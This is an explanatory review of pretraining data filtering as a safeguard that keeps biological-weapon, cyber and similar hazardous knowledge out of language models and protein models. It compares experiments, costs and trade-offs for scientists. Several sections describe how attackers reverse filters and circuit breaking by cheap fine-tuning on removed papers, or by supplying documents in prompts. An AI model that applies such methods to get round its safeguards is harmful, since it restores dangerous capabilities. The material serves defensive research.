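| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When each answer was rated separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they stayed nine or ten points above chance. Some of that gap may come from real knowledge and some from skill at spotting likely answers, an effect the researchers could reduce but not eliminate.

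The differences between the filters are too small to rank them. With 868 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the weak filter's small advantage on multiple choice could easily be due to chance. The table also does not show that the weak filter made the model better in general, because most of the gain came from the test of predicting the last word, and the unfiltered model's score on that test is 47 per cent in one of the paper's tables and 52 per cent in another.

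The filtered models could also have scored badly because the filter may have removed some multiple-choice questions from their training text. To check, O'Brien and colleagues further trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, which they had first screened with the blocklist. Both models' scores on WMDP-Bio rose by about two points. The gap of about ten points remained, so the filtered model's lower score did seem to reflect a lack of knowledge.

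The small effect on general ability surprised O'Brien and colleagues, who conclude in their plain-language article that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. This is reasonable for general ability, but a loss confined to virology would hardly change scores on the four tests. The models were also weak by current standards. The unfiltered model answered 53 per cent of the full WMDP-Bio test correctly, compared with 72 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size.

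### Further training on the missing material

An attacker with the weights can try to teach the model what the filter kept out. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by training filtered models on the hazardous papers themselves, the best available preparation for the test. The training made two passes through the papers, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's.

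They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. Circuit breaking did better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions before any attack, but further training, even on the unrelated Wikipedia text mentioned in the first section, soon undid it. Training on that text did not improve the filtered models' scores.

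Shilov and colleagues found a similar result in a smaller experiment. They removed biology knowledge from a model of 254 million parameters and measured how much biology text the model then needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. It needed 13 million tokens after a standard unlearning method, compared with 85 million after filtering, or 92 million if the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

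Filtering is clearly harder to reverse than these alternatives, but reversing it can still be cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the safeguard in O'Brien's models would cost less than $100. Their figure of about $50 assumes that the 17 hours on two GPUs covered all four fine-tuning runs. If each run took 17 hours, the cost would be $170 at the same hourly rate. Both figures are for an attack that did not bring the filtered models all the way up to the unfiltered model's score.

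O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 can almost certainly run more. They put more weight on the difficulty of finding good text to train on, and think that assembling it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Maiwald and colleagues also make their estimate conditional on the attacker having a suitable dataset. Whether filtering protects an open-weight model depends largely on how hard it is to get such a dataset. Filtering protects least where the missing knowledge is in published papers that an attacker can recognise and collect. It protects more where someone would have to assemble the knowledge from many sources, or where only specialists could tell good material from bad.

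Fine-tuning can cheaply undo the effect of filtering on protein models, which work with biological sequences instead of prose, when the removed data is easy to obtain. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models without viral proteins and then fine-tuned them on the removed sequences. Recovering the lost performance cost about $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

### Teaching false facts, and open-book tests

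O'Brien and colleagues hoped to strengthen the effect of filtering by teaching the model falsehoods in place of the missing facts. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers in two versions, one with errors that a non-expert would not notice and another that replaced the science with jumbled high-school cell biology. They then mixed these documents into the midtraining data of filtered models.

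Training on the false documents did not work. On multiple-choice questions the models learned slightly more slowly during fine-tuning attacks, but on other measures the false documents were more likely to raise scores than lower them. The researchers had not expected this and can only guess at the cause. The documents may have made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. Claude also rewrote each paper separately, so the false facts probably did not form a consistent set of beliefs.

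A more direct method has had better results, though only in small models and with medicine as a harmless stand-in. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data, then periodically interrupted training with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. The paper measured how well the model predicted medical papers, not whether it could help anyone in a laboratory. If the result holds for larger models, a developer would have a use for the documents its filter removes and would have to store them securely.

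Filtering also does not stop a model from using information it is given in a prompt or finds with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from summaries of hazardous papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summaries, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant summary.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely prevented them from using the summaries. The combination also resisted prompts containing 16 worked examples better than filtering alone did. None of the models withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text. The combination is attractive for a developer that keeps its weights private, because outsiders cannot do that fine-tuning. For an open-weight model, it mainly adds protection against people who would not bother with fine-tuning.

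### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues first compared six ways of recognising harmful CBRN text. The one that needed the least computation measured how densely a document mentioned names on a list. Another used fastText, a very fast classifier based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Two methods compared how well an ordinary model and a model primed with harmful text could predict a document. If the primed model predicted it much better, the document was probably harmful. The last two used a language model to apply a written set of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. In one, the researchers put the rules in a prompt to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the other, they fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled examples.

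They compared all but the name list by F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The prompted Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. The researchers used the small model because Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole dataset.

A classifier can score 0.94 and still have low precision on real data. Suppose half of the test documents were harmful and precision and recall were both 94 per cent. The classifier would then have wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the harmless documents. At the same rates, it would remove 940 harmful documents and 59,940 harmless ones from the invented dataset of a million documents, a precision of about 1.5 per cent. This may be partly why they eventually chose such a high threshold.

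Chen and colleagues also tried two combinations. Adding the name list to the small model made no consistent difference. Using Sonnet to check the documents the small model had flagged should have improved precision, as in the invented example. Instead, models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on CBRN questions than models trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suggest that the real documents differed too much from the generated ones on which Sonnet had done well, and that the prompt did not capture what made a document harmful. A second stage returns documents to the training data, so it can cancel the benefit of the first if it returns the wrong ones. Before relying on a second stage, a developer should test it on a sample of real documents that the first stage flagged.

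The researchers looked through some of the documents flagged as harmful and found that they matched the target. This suggests that the filter's precision is good, but it doesn't measure recall, the share of all harmful documents that the filter caught.

For the main experiment, they trained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They give the models' size only as "medium" and do not say what share of the documents the filter removed. They tested harmful knowledge with WMDP questions and harmless abilities with tests of prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and ordinary chemistry and biology. At the threshold of 0.939, none of the harmless abilities fell significantly.

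Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, which Chen and colleagues describe as a 33 per cent reduction. They measured it against chance. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points better than guessing and the filtered one 5.8 points better:

1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8/8.7 ≈ 33 per cent.

Subtracting chance is the right method, since a filter cannot take a model's accuracy much below guessing. But a reader who sees only "33 per cent" may imagine a much larger change than 2.9 points. The percentage is also less certain than the accuracies, which each have a margin of ±0.4 points. If these margins are standard errors, the standard error of the reduction is five or six percentage points.

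### Why the two results differ

Measured in the same way, the two experiments are closer than their raw scores suggest.

| Test and filter | Unfiltered | Filtered | Fall in points | Reduction relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP questions, Anthropic's filter | 33.7% | 30.8% | 2.9 | 33% |
| Full WMDP-Bio, weak filter | 52.8% | 41.2% | 11.6 | 42% |
| 868 multiple-choice questions, weak filter | 43.0% | 34.0% | 9.0 | 50% |
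| Answers rated separately, weak filter | 36.3% | 26.8% | 9.6 | 84% |

Much of the difference in points comes from the starting scores. Anthropic's unfiltered model was less than nine points better than guessing, so even a perfect filter could not have lowered its score by 11.6 points. To make sure there was knowledge for the filter to remove, O'Brien and colleagues included a lot of scientific text in midtraining and trained the unfiltered model until it scored above 50 per cent on the full test.

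The choice of test also affects the result. Chen and colleagues do not mention removing questions that a model can answer from the options alone. A filter can do little to lower scores on such questions, so the 33 per cent may understate how much knowledge their filter removed. The table shows how large this effect can be, with the same weak filter achieving anything from 42 to 84 per cent depending on the version of the test.

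O'Brien and colleagues also filtered more aggressively, preferring to remove too much rather than miss something, while Chen and colleagues chose a setting that did no significant harm to the other abilities they tested. It is impossible to say how much of the gap this difference explains without knowing how much text Anthropic removed.

The most important difference may be in the labels. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filter on a collection that included the papers behind the WMDP questions, so it was very good at finding the text that WMDP covers. Anthropic's classifier was meant to find text that was harmful under the company's rules. WMDP questions are deliberately about harmless neighbouring knowledge, much of which a classifier working as intended might leave in the data. If so, a modest fall in WMDP scores is compatible with a larger loss of the knowledge Anthropic wanted to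 remove, though the company published no test that could show it.

A developer filtering for a real threat will not have the papers that an attacker's questions draw on, so it should expect its filter to work less well than O'Brien's filters did on WMDP-Bio. Experts who have not seen the filter's labels should write the final test.

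## Filtering single tokens, and how the effect changes with model size

A document filter keeps or removes whole documents, which works badly when the hazardous part is short. If a 3,000-word history of a laboratory contains 60 words of useful technique, a filter set at any threshold will either remove the document and lose 2,940 harmless words, or keep it and let the technique through.

Language models can learn from such fragments. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford note that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase. They propose filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge (the forget domain) while keeping other knowledge (the retain domain), of which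 biology was the closest to medicine.

Their training data was a collection of educational web pages, and only about 23 per cent of the documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18 per cent of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical. Removing the flagged documents would therefore have discarded as much non-medical text as medical text, and still left medical tokens in many of the others.

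### Labelling tokens and hiding them

Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a word such as "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They had Claude models describe the features and pick out the medical ones. Of these, 600 passed quality checks. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of the 600. They then extended the label to any neighbouring token that activated at least one, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. This is meant to label all of "insert the catheter" as medical, not only "catheter".

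Running this procedure on the whole dataset would have taken too much compute, so they used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a classifier that needs less. It combines a small model that processes text forwards with one that processes it backwards, so it uses the words on both sides of each token. On web pages it had an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, the larger model that O'Brien and colleagues had used for documents.

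The developer can then hide the labelled tokens in two ways. In loss masking, training minimises

−Σ m · log p(next token | the tokens before it),

where m is 0 if the next token is medical and 1 otherwise. The model still reads the medical words as context, but training never rewards it for predicting them. In removal, the developer also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. Masking keeps sentences intact but may let the model learn something about the hidden words from their surroundings. Removal prevents this and leaves gaps in the text.

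### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured their loss on medical papers. They express the effect of a filter as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss.

For the largest models, the slowdown on medical text was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size. In a separate comparison on models of 521 million parameters, with both filters set at varying levels of strictness, token filtering did less damage to biology knowledge than document filtering for the same damage to medical knowledge.

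The growth with size follows from the shape of the loss curves. If the unfiltered models' medical loss falls as a·C^(−b) and the filtered models' as a′·C^(−b′), setting the two equal gives

slowdown = (a′/a)^(1/b) · C^(1 − b′/b),

where C is the computation used for the filtered model. Filtering made the loss fall more slowly with computation, so b′ was smaller than b and the slowdown rose with C.

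These runs used about 20 training tokens per parameter, so computation grew with the square of the parameter count. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore means that the token-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million. With document filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model with about 330 million. Since 22 million is well below the smallest model in the series, the 7,000-fold figure probably depends on extending the curve for unfiltered models beyond the measured data. The large difference between the two filters' effects is more reliable than the exact figure.

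This gap was smaller on medical exam questions, because both kinds of filtering brought scores on two standard tests close to chance. It was larger on open questions, where the largest models trained with token filtering gave correct answers at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, while document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Scores on other subjects stayed about the same, apart from a slight drop in biology.

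### When the labels are wrong

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11 per cent of tokens. Rathi and Radford added more errors by flipping some of the classifier's labels at random. The first few added errors weakened the filter a great deal, and further errors had less effect.

A developer that cannot improve its classifier can make the filter stricter. In tests on models of up to 521 million parameters, this gave a better balance between the two domains as the models grew, because larger models could learn the retain domain from the remaining data. But stricter filters also reduced performance generally. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studies filters for text quality, finds that training on unfiltered data can work best with enough computation, which is a reason to expect this loss to persist.

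Rough labels can be good enough for training the classifier. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. When Rathi and Radford used a weak token classifier to label data for a stronger one, the stronger one outperformed the weak one, but with document classifiers it did worse. The token classifier results are encouraging for weapons-related text, because few people are qualified to label it and marking individual words would take them a long time.

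Starting the filter 40 per cent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, so a developer cannot make up for unfiltered early data by filtering only the later data.

### Later training and refusals

An attacker could fine-tune a finished model, which takes far less training than repeating the original run 7,000 times. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until each matched the unfiltered model. For comparison, they used RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to produce meaningless internal activity when it reads text on the subject it is meant to forget. At 1.8 billion parameters, matching the unfiltered model took 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens after document filtering as after RMU, three times as many after loss masking and 13 times as many after token removal.

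The advantage over RMU grew with model size, but larger models of every kind, including filtered ones, needed a smaller share of their original training computation to catch up. The advantage of document filtering was also much smaller than in the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, where filtered models took 6.5 to 7 times as long to catch up as RMU models.

Rathi and Radford tested a possible concern for developers, that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered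 model learned the task badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

They think the model learns to tell words it was trained on from words it was not, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful. This would also explain why models trained with token filtering were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were missing from their training. A developer that removes all of virology probably cannot teach the model to refuse questions about weapons while still answering questions about vaccines.

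### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A model learns normally from whatever a filter misses. Gradient routing is meant to limit the resulting damage. During training, a program calculates a gradient, the direction in which to shift every weight, for each batch of text. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposes blocking parts of the gradient depending on the data, so that chosen text changes only chosen parts of the network, which the developer can later delete.

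Shilov and colleagues, whose version reserves a small set of parameters for hazardous text, measured how much a model learned from unlabelled hazardous text outside that set. They call this leakage:

leakage = hazardous tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / hazardous tokens that the labels missed.

For a filter, leakage is 100 per cent by definition. In an experiment with Spanish as the forbidden knowledge, the labels missed 144 million Spanish tokens, but after the reserved parameters were deleted, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7 per cent. This is probably because the labelled examples had already made the reserved parameters the part of the network that handled Spanish. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

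Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each hazardous subject its own small module beside the main network. Training text on a subject always updates that subject's module, and updates the main network about half the time. The developer can then switch modules on or off, producing several versions of the model from one training run. With complete labels, the results closely matched those of separately filtered models. With half the labels missing, a filtered model of 400 million parameters predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an unfiltered model 85 per cent of the way through training, while the modular model did only as well as an unfiltered model 60 per cent of the way through. These are slowdowns of only about 1.2-fold and 1.7-fold.

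These methods require training from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, 2026) instead worked with already trained mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. They copied the experts whose use rose most on hazardous text compared with general text. They trained the copies on hazardous text and the original experts on general text, then deleted the copies and applied a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

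This lowered the WMDP-Bio score of the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model from 83.2 to 32.4 per cent. After further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary text, the score rose to 42.8 per cent, while the score for the best competing unlearning method rose from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent. However, in Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer does this further training with the extra experts attached and deletes them afterwards, so the comparison is weak evidence about an attacker who has only the public weights.

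| Method | What hazardous text can change | Training from scratch? | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token removal (Rathi and Radford) | Nothing, if labelled | Yes | 1.8 billion parameters |
| Reserved parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | The reserved set, later zeroed | Yes | 254 million |
| Modules (Roland and colleagues) | Its own module, and the main network about half the time | Yes | 5 billion |
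| Added experts (Jin and colleagues) | The added experts and the router | No | 35 billion |

Token removal is the simplest of these methods for a developer that is confident in its labels, because it changes the data and the loss but not the network. The case for removable parts is strongest when labels are poor, or when the developer also wants a full version of the model for vetted users.

### From small models to frontier models

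The best support for the trend with model size comes from Roland and colleagues, who tested filtering on seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In these runs the filter left virology in and removed nuclear physics, cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Nuclear physics and cybersecurity are closer to the real hazards than general medicine is. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on the removed subjects and stayed small on others. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on a removed subject mostly by learning the general structure of language, which it can learn from the remaining text, while more of a larger model's improvement depends on material specific to the subject.

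They also found that larger filtered models resisted fine-tuning better, but this is partly due to how the test was set up. At every model size, the attack used about half a million tokens on each forbidden subject, though a real attacker could collect more. Half a million tokens is about a fifth of the text on the subject in the smallest unfiltered model's training data, but only 0.2 per cent of the text on it in the largest model's.

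Larger models may also learn more from whatever a filter misses. Shilov and colleagues cite research in which the number of deliberately planted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If hazardous documents work the same way, a frontier developer needs a more accurate filter than a small laboratory does. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats this as an unanswered question. It also cites a 2025 finding that one implementation of filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend could reverse in very capable models.

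The 5-billion-parameter model was far from the frontier. Training it took roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations, about 3,000 times fewer than the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Roland and colleagues also trained only one model per method at each of their two largest sizes, and both scaling studies relied mainly on loss rather than tests of practical help.

Medicine is also easier to filter than weapons work, because it is a broad subject with a recognisable vocabulary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains than on narrow behaviours. Rathi and Radford could also take their labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, which a company building the world's most capable model cannot do.

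A frontier developer can test the trend on its own data before committing to a filter. It would train a series of small models with and without the filter, measure the slowdown on text chosen by specialists, and check that the slowdown is still growing at the largest size it can train. It should repeat the series with some hazardous documents left in, because the real filter will miss some.

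## What filtering does not prevent, and what it costs legitimate users

Even a perfect filter controls only what a model learns during training. The model can still read a document that a user supplies or that it finds with a search tool, and a capable model may work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering also makes the model less useful to doctors and scientists who have good reasons to ask for the removed knowledge. In early 2026 these problems led to a public disagreement between Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, and Kyle O'Brien, first author on *Deep Ignorance*.

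### Why Anthropic decided against relying on a filter

Wei explained why Anthropic had looked into filtering against chemical and biological weapons and decided it was not the right approach. He granted its main attraction, which is that if a model knows nothing about a subject, an attacker gains nothing by stealing its weights or finding a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round its refusals. But removing only the text directly about such weapons had made little difference to what the models could do. Removing more had mixed results, and Wei thought an effective filter would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the model would become much less useful for science.

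Wei expected the problem to get worse as models use tools to do their own research and rely less on memory. Anthropic had also tried filtering for this, but it did not gain enough assurance against misuse. It preferred its constitutional classifiers, software that screens requests and answers according to written rules, because it can update them when someone finds a new jailbreak. Wei did not rule out filtering subjects with little legitimate use.

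He gave no figures, and Anthropic's report on its 2025 experiment sounds much more encouraging. But the two accounts are compatible, because a company would need a far larger effect than the 2.9-point fall in that experiment to rely on a filter.

O'Brien welcomed Wei's account but wanted more detail before drawing conclusions. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or several stages of filtering, and whether its tests were textbook exams or practical tasks written by experts. He also asked whether the company had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, and whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects. In his own team's work, such replacement had prevented most of the damage to ordinary biology knowledge. A crude filter could perform poorly even if a careful one would work well. Without these details, Wei's account is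 good evidence of why one company made its decision but weak evidence about filtering in general.

### Looking up what the filter removed

Wei's point about tools is now harder to answer. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues thought it mattered little that a filtered model could use facts from a prompt or a search, because a person could look up the same facts without the model.

By autumn 2026, one of the researchers had publicly withdrawn this argument, which assumed chatbots that mostly answer questions, whereas agents now carry out long stretches of work. The researcher already knows how to program but still gets a great deal of help from agents that automate experiments. Similarly, an attacker who can find a paper may not be able to apply it, and could gain from a model that reads it and helps with the next step.

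Still, the 2025 experiment tested the easiest case for the model, because the researchers gave it the right summary. An agent has to find the document itself and judge whether it is relevant and correct, which is harder without background knowledge. A developer can measure how much harder by comparing the filtered model's performance with only a search tool to its performance with the documents in the prompt. If the model does much worse with the search tool, the filter still gives some protection.

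When a model searches for information, it also produces queries and retrieved pages that monitoring software can check, whereas when it answers from memory, the answer may be the only sign that it has the information. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can block those pages or end the session, but it has no such control over a downloaded copy.

### Working out what is missing

People worked out today's dangerous techniques without being taught them, so a sufficiently capable model could in principle work them out from general knowledge. It might not need to be very inventive, because textbooks, news reports and fiction contain scattered pieces of the removed material. To prevent this entirely, a developer would have to remove most of the related science or weaken the model's ability to reason.

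The published experiments give some reason to doubt that models can easily fill in the gaps left by filtering. Both *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and Roland and colleagues found that filtering had more effect on larger models, whereas it should have less if larger models easily filled in the gaps. Neither study used models near the frontier, so neither shows what a frontier model could reconstruct given hours to reason about a problem.

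How much filtering prevents probably differs between subjects. A model that writes software can run the program, read the error message and try again, so it can become good at hacking through general programming practice. Much of biology consists of facts that researchers had to measure in a laboratory because they don't follow from general principles. A model is less likely to guess these facts correctly, and it cannot check a guess by running a program.

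A recent cybersecurity case suggests how much ability can remain after filtering. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement-learning tasks of Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. The company announced the model in October 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. It failed twice as often as that version but still outperformed its predecessor. Nobody had independently verified the results, and they do not show whether the remaining skill came from general programming or from material the filter missed.

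A developer could safely test whether a model can infer filtered knowledge by removing a small, harmless branch of science from its training data. The developer would then give the model problems from that branch, described in ordinary terms, with plenty of time to reason. If the model solved them, the developer should expect that a model could infer filtered weapons-related knowledge in the same way.

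### What doctors and scientists lose

The general tests in the published experiments could easily miss a loss limited to one specialist subject. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that hazardous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and chains of cause and effect. For example, a doctor treating a rare infection and a team developing a vaccine both need parts of virology that would also interest an attacker.

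Missing knowledge is also harder for a user to notice than a refusal. A doctor who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but a filtered model may instead give a fluent wrong answer, as in the botulism example in the previous section. A developer that filters should therefore say publicly, in broad terms, which subjects it removed, and train the model to warn users when a question is about one of them.

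Publishing the subjects would also help address concerns about censorship. *Position* (2026), which examines how censors could use AI safety methods, notes that filtering allows a developer to suppress chosen information. Retraining a model from scratch takes money, expertise and access to the whole training system, which limits who can suppress information this way directly. But someone who filters or alters a public dataset can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. A developer has good reason to keep its exact criteria for weapons-related text secret, but this secrecy makes it harder for users to find out whether the filter removed anything else.

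*Mark, Don't Erase* proposes leaving the hazardous text in the data. During further pretraining, the developer puts a special marker before each hazardous sentence, so the model can learn the material together with a sign that it is hazardous. In the paper's experiments, models that retained more of this knowledge were better at refusing the right requests. The approach could suit a closed model that many scientists use, but it is much less suitable for an open-weight model because the knowledge stays in the weights.

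### One version for the public and one for vetted users

O'Brien suggested that a developer could reduce the harm to science by training one base model on filtered data and splitting it into two versions after midtraining. More than 99 per cent of users would get the general version, which might match a first-year doctoral student's knowledge of biology. The developer would train the other version further on the removed documents and offer it only to registered users, such as professional biologists.

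Experiments by Roland and colleagues support the technical part of this proposal. The researchers wanted five versions of an 800-million-parameter model, one without any of four specialist subjects and four that each kept one of them. Training the five separately on filtered data took five times as much computation as training one. Training a shared base model and then teaching each copy its own subject took no more than a single ordinary run, and gave similar results.

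Running several full copies is expensive, so Roland and colleagues also tried adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to the shared model. These worked about as well for one subject at a time, but performance fell when several were active. The separate modules described in the previous section combined without this loss. Four such modules give 16 possible versions, so a developer could serve a virologist who also needs nuclear physics without a separate training run. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a clean split may be impossible where wanted and unwanted abilities overlap heavily, and that they do not know how post-training would affect the split.

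Deciding who qualifies may be harder than training the versions. CEPI, which funds vaccine development against epidemic diseases, is planning managed access to its own AI system for pandemic preparedness. It calls access for all responsible users worldwide a key challenge and wants clear, objective criteria set in advance. Registration also suits a research institute better than a hospital doctor with one urgent question. The version for vetted users contains everything the developer withheld from the public, so it needs stronger protection against theft and against people who pass the checks dishonestly.

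### Do good safeguards make filtering redundant?

Wei's argument can be taken further. Suppose a filter works perfectly, but the model can still find the missing facts online. The developer must then stop the model from finding or using them, for instance by training it not to or by screening its answers. If this safeguard works, it should also stop an unfiltered model from using what it remembers, so the filter adds nothing.

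Safeguards that check the model's final answer work mostly the same whether the facts came from memory or from a website, because a dangerous answer looks the same either way. Safeguards that only monitor the model's searches cannot detect what it recalls. Filtering the training data makes this monitoring more useful because the model has to search for facts it would otherwise remember.

The argument also assumes that the safeguards never fail. Let q be the chance that an attacker gets past them, and h the amount of help the model then gives. A filter changes only h, so

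benefit of filtering = q × (h without the filter − h with it).

Suppose 10,000 people try to misuse a closed model and the safeguards stop all but 10 of them, so q, the share who get through, is 0.001. A filter that halves the model's help affects only those 10. With an open-weight model, whose safeguards users can remove, q is close to 1 and the same filter affects nearly all 10,000. The filter hinders legitimate scientists equally in both cases. A company with a closed model and strong screening could therefore reasonably decide against a broad filter, but this reasoning would not apply to a company about to publish its weights.

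A closed developer may not know its own q, however. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological screening did not cover conversations with contractors for a period. Anthropic later had a model check every human message from that period, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the lapse had raised real-world risk, but acknowledged that before April 2026 someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of its suppliers. A filter would still limit what the model knows if screening is off or someone steals the weights.

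The calculation has a different weakness for open-weight models, because attackers can raise h again by fine-tuning the model or giving it documents. The benefit is therefore smaller against skilled and patient attackers. The suppression method that Glarou and Jaggi tested makes fine-tuning take more work, and in their experiments larger models lost less other knowledge for the same level of protection. The method does not protect against supplied documents. The *Deep Ignorance* researcher who withdrew the argument about search tools now worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and wants developers of open-weight models to invest in stronger methods.

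### Models of genes and proteins

Scientists use biological sequence models to predict what a DNA or protein sequence does and to design new sequences. Developers usually publish the models' weights, and their preferred safeguard has been to filter the training data. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals, plants and fungi). The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

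Both exclusions had an effect. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, report that the two models did poorly on tests involving the excluded kinds of virus. But some of the same researchers later trained Evo 2 further on the excluded kind of data, and its predictions about such viruses improved. Since nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, they could not tell how much of the safeguard they had undone.

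Maiwald and colleagues compared filtered protein models with unfiltered ones. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, though the margin of error was wide, from 13 to 60 per cent. On other proteins, they improved 99 per cent as much. A filter can therefore be highly selective in this field, mainly disadvantaging people who study viruses, including vaccine researchers. However, fine-tuning on the removed data cheaply reverses the effect.

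These tests measured predictions about proteins, and Maiwald and colleagues stress that no established method converts such scores into a risk of harm. They conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models, or to the data that would undo the filter. Their results give some support to controlling the data. When they removed only certain virus families, performance fell mainly on those families, which suggests that a model needs data on a family to perform well on it and cannot easily generalise from others.

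### Controlling the data itself

Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting new biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest would contain the vast majority of data and carry no restrictions. Higher levels would cover data from which a model could learn increasingly dangerous properties of viruses. Controls would increase with each level, from access logs and download limits to identity checks and approval of each use. At the top two levels, scientists would run their programs on the data inside a secure computing environment and could take out only results that had passed a check.

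The proposal covers only newly created data, so it cannot withdraw what is already public, which Maiwald and colleagues say includes most of the data relevant to protein models. It could still keep more informative datasets from attackers in future. The proposal assumes that laboratory measurements of what viruses do are more useful for dangerous purposes than their sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models could learn enough from sequences.

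*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, likewise recommends restricting only a narrow set of pathogen data and having governments reassess the limits regularly. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers it an open question whether controls on data about human pathogens would be enough. Broader controls would be harder to evade but would slow a wider range of ordinary research.

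Delay is the main burden on scientists. Bloomfield and colleagues note that American committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data. Bloomfield's group wants an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear rules, guaranteed deadlines for decisions, a right of appeal, and public money for a secure computing platform that small laboratories could use. They would also lift the data restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak.

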